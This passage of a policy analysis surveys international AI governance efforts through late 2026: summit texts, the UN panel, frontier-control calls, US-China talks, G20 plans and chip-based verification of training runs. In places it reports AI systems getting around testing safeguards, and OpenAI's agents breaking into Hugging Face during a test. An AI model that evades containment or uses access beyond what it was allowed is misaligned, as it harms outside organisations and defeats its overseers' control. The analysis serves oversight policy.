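| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | "severe risks" from named capabilities | China |
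| Paris, 2025 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", with no thresholds for frontier models | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | None |

The long list of signatures on the New Delhi text means little because almost any government can endorse trustworthy AI, just as almost any could endorse "risk-based policies" in 2023. The Seoul statement would have required governments to agree on which risks were too high, and they did not finish that work.

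Technical cooperation has lasted better. In 2024 several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It compares testing methods but cannot require anyone to use them.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research in annual reports but does not prescribe policy or cover military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

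The two bodies partly address the complaint that a few rich countries were writing the rules, because every UN member can take part in the dialogue. An annual report comes out more often than the climate panel's assessments, though once a year is still slow for AI. Neither body can set standards or inspect companies.

### The call of 21 September 2026

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, initially signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the list of signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

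The signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
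- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This is much closer to the 2023 proposals for an international regulator than anything the summits had produced. But the word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, and the text does not specify who would make the tests compulsory. The governments that signed could have promised to require the tests by law, but did not. Their proposed institution could convene states after a model crossed a threshold, but the text does not give it power to stop the model's development or release.

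The 400 scientists who published a letter on 13 October had a narrower aim. CNA reported that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing models that are good at cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually be made public. They also asked organisations to adopt strict containment without waiting for the new body.

This proposal has a practical advantage over a general AI regulator, because governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that a model in a hacking test should not be able to reach a hospital's systems. A register would also let laboratories learn from each other's accidents. However, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act may not cover accidents during internal tests, though.

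### What companies and governments promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting text as a way to speed up work begun at earlier meetings, including the Seoul commitments and the September call.

Sources differ on who signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) names nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

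The most concrete promise is the developers' commitment to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened, a stage that many of the laws handle badly. Governments and companies also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare results from different laboratories much more easily.

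The signatories also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. In a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised standards for frontier models, a company has nothing to comply with.

Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with their existing arrangements. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, whereas the September call had asked governments to share such reports. For open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks force, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Seoul company commitments at least required each signatory to set its own limits.

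Only five countries appear on both the September list and the Dutch government's Paris list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Spain signed only the September text, and Britain, France and Japan signed only the Paris one. The lists show wide interest in cooperation, but no stable group of countries is behind one plan yet.

### The United States and China

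Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle was important, but it did not limit how either country develops AI.

Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue". The difference seems to be only in the name, since Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and the two descriptions are otherwise almost identical.

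Bessent explained the plans on 10 November, before travelling to a meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

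If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the United States. A quick warning from the US government could prevent retaliation, but the government can't give one until the laboratory discovers the break-in. In July, OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the government could not have warned anyone sooner. The channel would work much better if both countries also required laboratories to monitor their tests and report accidents promptly.

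### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The leaders' summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

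Burnham was worried above all that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. AISI had told him that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
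- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

None of these is new. Their value would depend on the technical standards that AISI promised to publish before the G20 summit in Miami, and on whether governments applied those standards. For example, "step in" could mean that a company has a shutdown button or that a regulator can order the company to use it.

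The United States, by contrast, would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, a White House official said in September (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). As host, it had also cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and given priority to deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

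The Miami summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Burnham said he would outline his ideas there. But the Greek news site Enikos reported that people familiar with the government's thinking had told Politico he would probably avoid any major move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. The argument for this order is that Britain hosts few of the leading developers, so common rules would reach more of them than a British law would. But a G20 agreement needs support from the United States and China, so waiting for one lets either country delay British law. Britain could require incident reports and secure testing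 in the meantime. It would also find it easier to persuade other countries to adopt a standard that it already enforces.

### Why would a state hold back?

A government may refuse to join an AI agreement because it wants an advantage over a rival or because it fears the rival will cheat, and these motives need different remedies.

Suppose two states can each comply with a limit on large training runs or ignore it and race ahead. The table gives two sets of illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

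| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races while the other complies | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores one point more by racing, whatever the other state does. Both therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if neither had raced.

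In the assurance game, each state prefers to comply if the other does. It races only to avoid being left behind. If a state thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

complying: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Complying is better if *p* is above 50%. Two states that both want the limit could still race because neither trusts the other enough.

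Now suppose that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation early. If they do, the other state stops complying too, and both get 2. Because this removes most of the danger of being cheated, a state in the assurance game now needs to be only a little over 10% confident that the other will comply.

Verification makes cheating less rewarding in the prisoner's dilemma. With an 80% chance of early detection, a state that races against one that complies expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 it would get by complying. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each state complies if it is more than 25% confident that the other will. Verification has this effect only if the chance of early detection is above 50% and the other state would respond to a violation. If inspectors found a violation and the other state did nothing, the cheating state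 would still get 4.

Which game better describes the United States and China depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who expects an uncontrolled model to harm the country that built it has little to gain from building one first, as in the assurance game. A leader who sees AI mainly as a source of military and economic power faces something more like the prisoner's dilemma. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has made beating China in AI a priority and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet his government also agreed to the incident channel, which makes sense only if it thinks the two countries share some dangers.

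In practice, coordination involves more than two states, companies make many of the decisions, and a government may comply with one rule while breaking another. An inspection can also reveal how a laboratory trains its models, so a state that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors.

### What could inspectors check?

An agreement on training would be easiest to verify by inspecting the chips, the data centres that hold them, and the work the chips are doing.

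Few companies make AI chips, and they could record each chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors could then visit a random sample to check whether the chips were still where they should be. A chip could also help to prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 km from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network also causes delays. These records would also miss chips that smugglers had already moved or that a country had made secretly.

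Very large data centres are harder to hide than small ones because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Heim and Koessler's example of a 10^25 FLOP run used about 5,300 A100 chips for ten weeks. At up to 400 watts each, those chips would need only about 2 megawatts. The 1,000 chips in Trager and colleagues' example of a licensing threshold would need 0.4 megawatts. Neither site would stand out in satellite images, and newer chips do more work with the same power. A limit on the very largest runs would therefore be much easier to verify from outside a country than the 10^24 FLOP limit that several researchers suggested in 2023.

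**Training runs** are the hardest to check, because a data centre used to train a model can look identical to one used to answer customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the run. Inspectors could then check whether the developer had reported the run honestly by repeating a small part of it and comparing the result with the fingerprint.

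How often inspectors visit also matters. Suppose a forbidden run takes ten weeks and inspectors arrive unannounced at random times. Their chance of arriving during the run would be about 32% if they visited every six months on average, 54% if every three months, and 90% if every month. Under the payoffs above, visits every six months would not deter cheating, and even a visit during the run might come too late to matter. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips had done between visits.

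Of these methods, satellite photography, sales records and site visits have long been part of arms control. Methods for proving what a chip has computed are still mostly research, and no international agreement relies on them. Even for domestic rules, governments mostly rely on the compute figures that developers report.

Verification would also miss much of what makes models more capable, such as improving a model after the main training run, combining many agents, or copying stolen weights. To detect these activities, states would have to rely more on evaluators and employees inside the companies. The governments that signed the Paris declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help, though an employee in an authoritarian country takes a far greater risk by using one.

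### Does regulation hand the lead to a rival?

Opponents of unilateral rules argue that if one country slows its companies down, a rival will build the most powerful systems first. They say the rival would gain military and economic power, and the more cautious country would have less influence over how anyone uses AI. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not.

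The strength of this argument depends on how much delay a rule causes. In 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. That is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, but if the lead is about that long, the average wait of 5.7 months for a licence under The Future Society's assumptions could use up most or all of it. Three weeks of extra testing would use up between a tenth and a sixth. A strict compute limit in one country alone would set that country back even further, and the argument is strongest in that case.

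It is much weaker against the American and European laws passed so far, which cost little compared with training a frontier model and do not make companies wait for permission. China requires chatbots to pass an assessment before a public launch, so American companies would not be the only ones facing rules.

Some rules can help the leading country keep its lead in AI. A law that makes companies guard their models' weights does this, because a foreign government that steals the weights gets the result of years of research for almost nothing. Rules on containing models during tests can also prevent accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which delayed later work at OpenAI.

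A rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market has the further advantage of binding foreign competitors. The EU's rules, for example, cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models there. Such rules do not cover research that a foreign company keeps inside its own country. To regulate that research, the foreign government would have to cooperate, which is a good reason for the United States and China to keep talking even while each regulates its own companies.

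### Starting with the willing

British officials have described their plan as something like a "coalition of the willing", in which countries that want common rules go ahead without the rest. Parts of one already exist. On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other countries. That help is worth having because AISI's budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which has about $10 million a year.

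A small group of countries could agree on standards faster and try them out. Its members could accept each other's test results, so developers would not have to repeat the same evaluation in every country. They could also practise verification methods on their own data centres. If the methods worked without revealing secrets, larger states would have one less reason to refuse them.

The obvious weakness is that most frontier developers are in countries that have not joined. Canada and Norway can comply fully with an agreement without changing the race between the United States and China. Britain has the expertise to test American models, but it lost access to some of them in September when the US government objected.

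The smaller states have some influence. American companies want to sell to them, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration although their own government did not. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and Japan is another important supplier of chipmaking equipment. Together they could make access to this equipment depend on accepting inspections, much as Trager and colleagues proposed, though this would be expensive for them. The National reports that a new measure to limit China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, has already met opposition in the Netherlands.

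A coalition can also make a wider agreement harder. In November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to an editorial in The National. Protecting models from theft is sensible, but China has objected since 2023 to exclusive blocs and to using technology to hold other countries back. If a safety coalition had the same members and also restricted chip exports, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that its main purpose was to keep China behind.

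A coalition on safety would therefore do better to publish its conditions for joining and apply them equally to its friends. It could also share some information with everyone from the start, such as incident warnings and methods for containing dangerous tests. This information would do little to help a rival build a stronger model, and every country is safer if its rivals use it.
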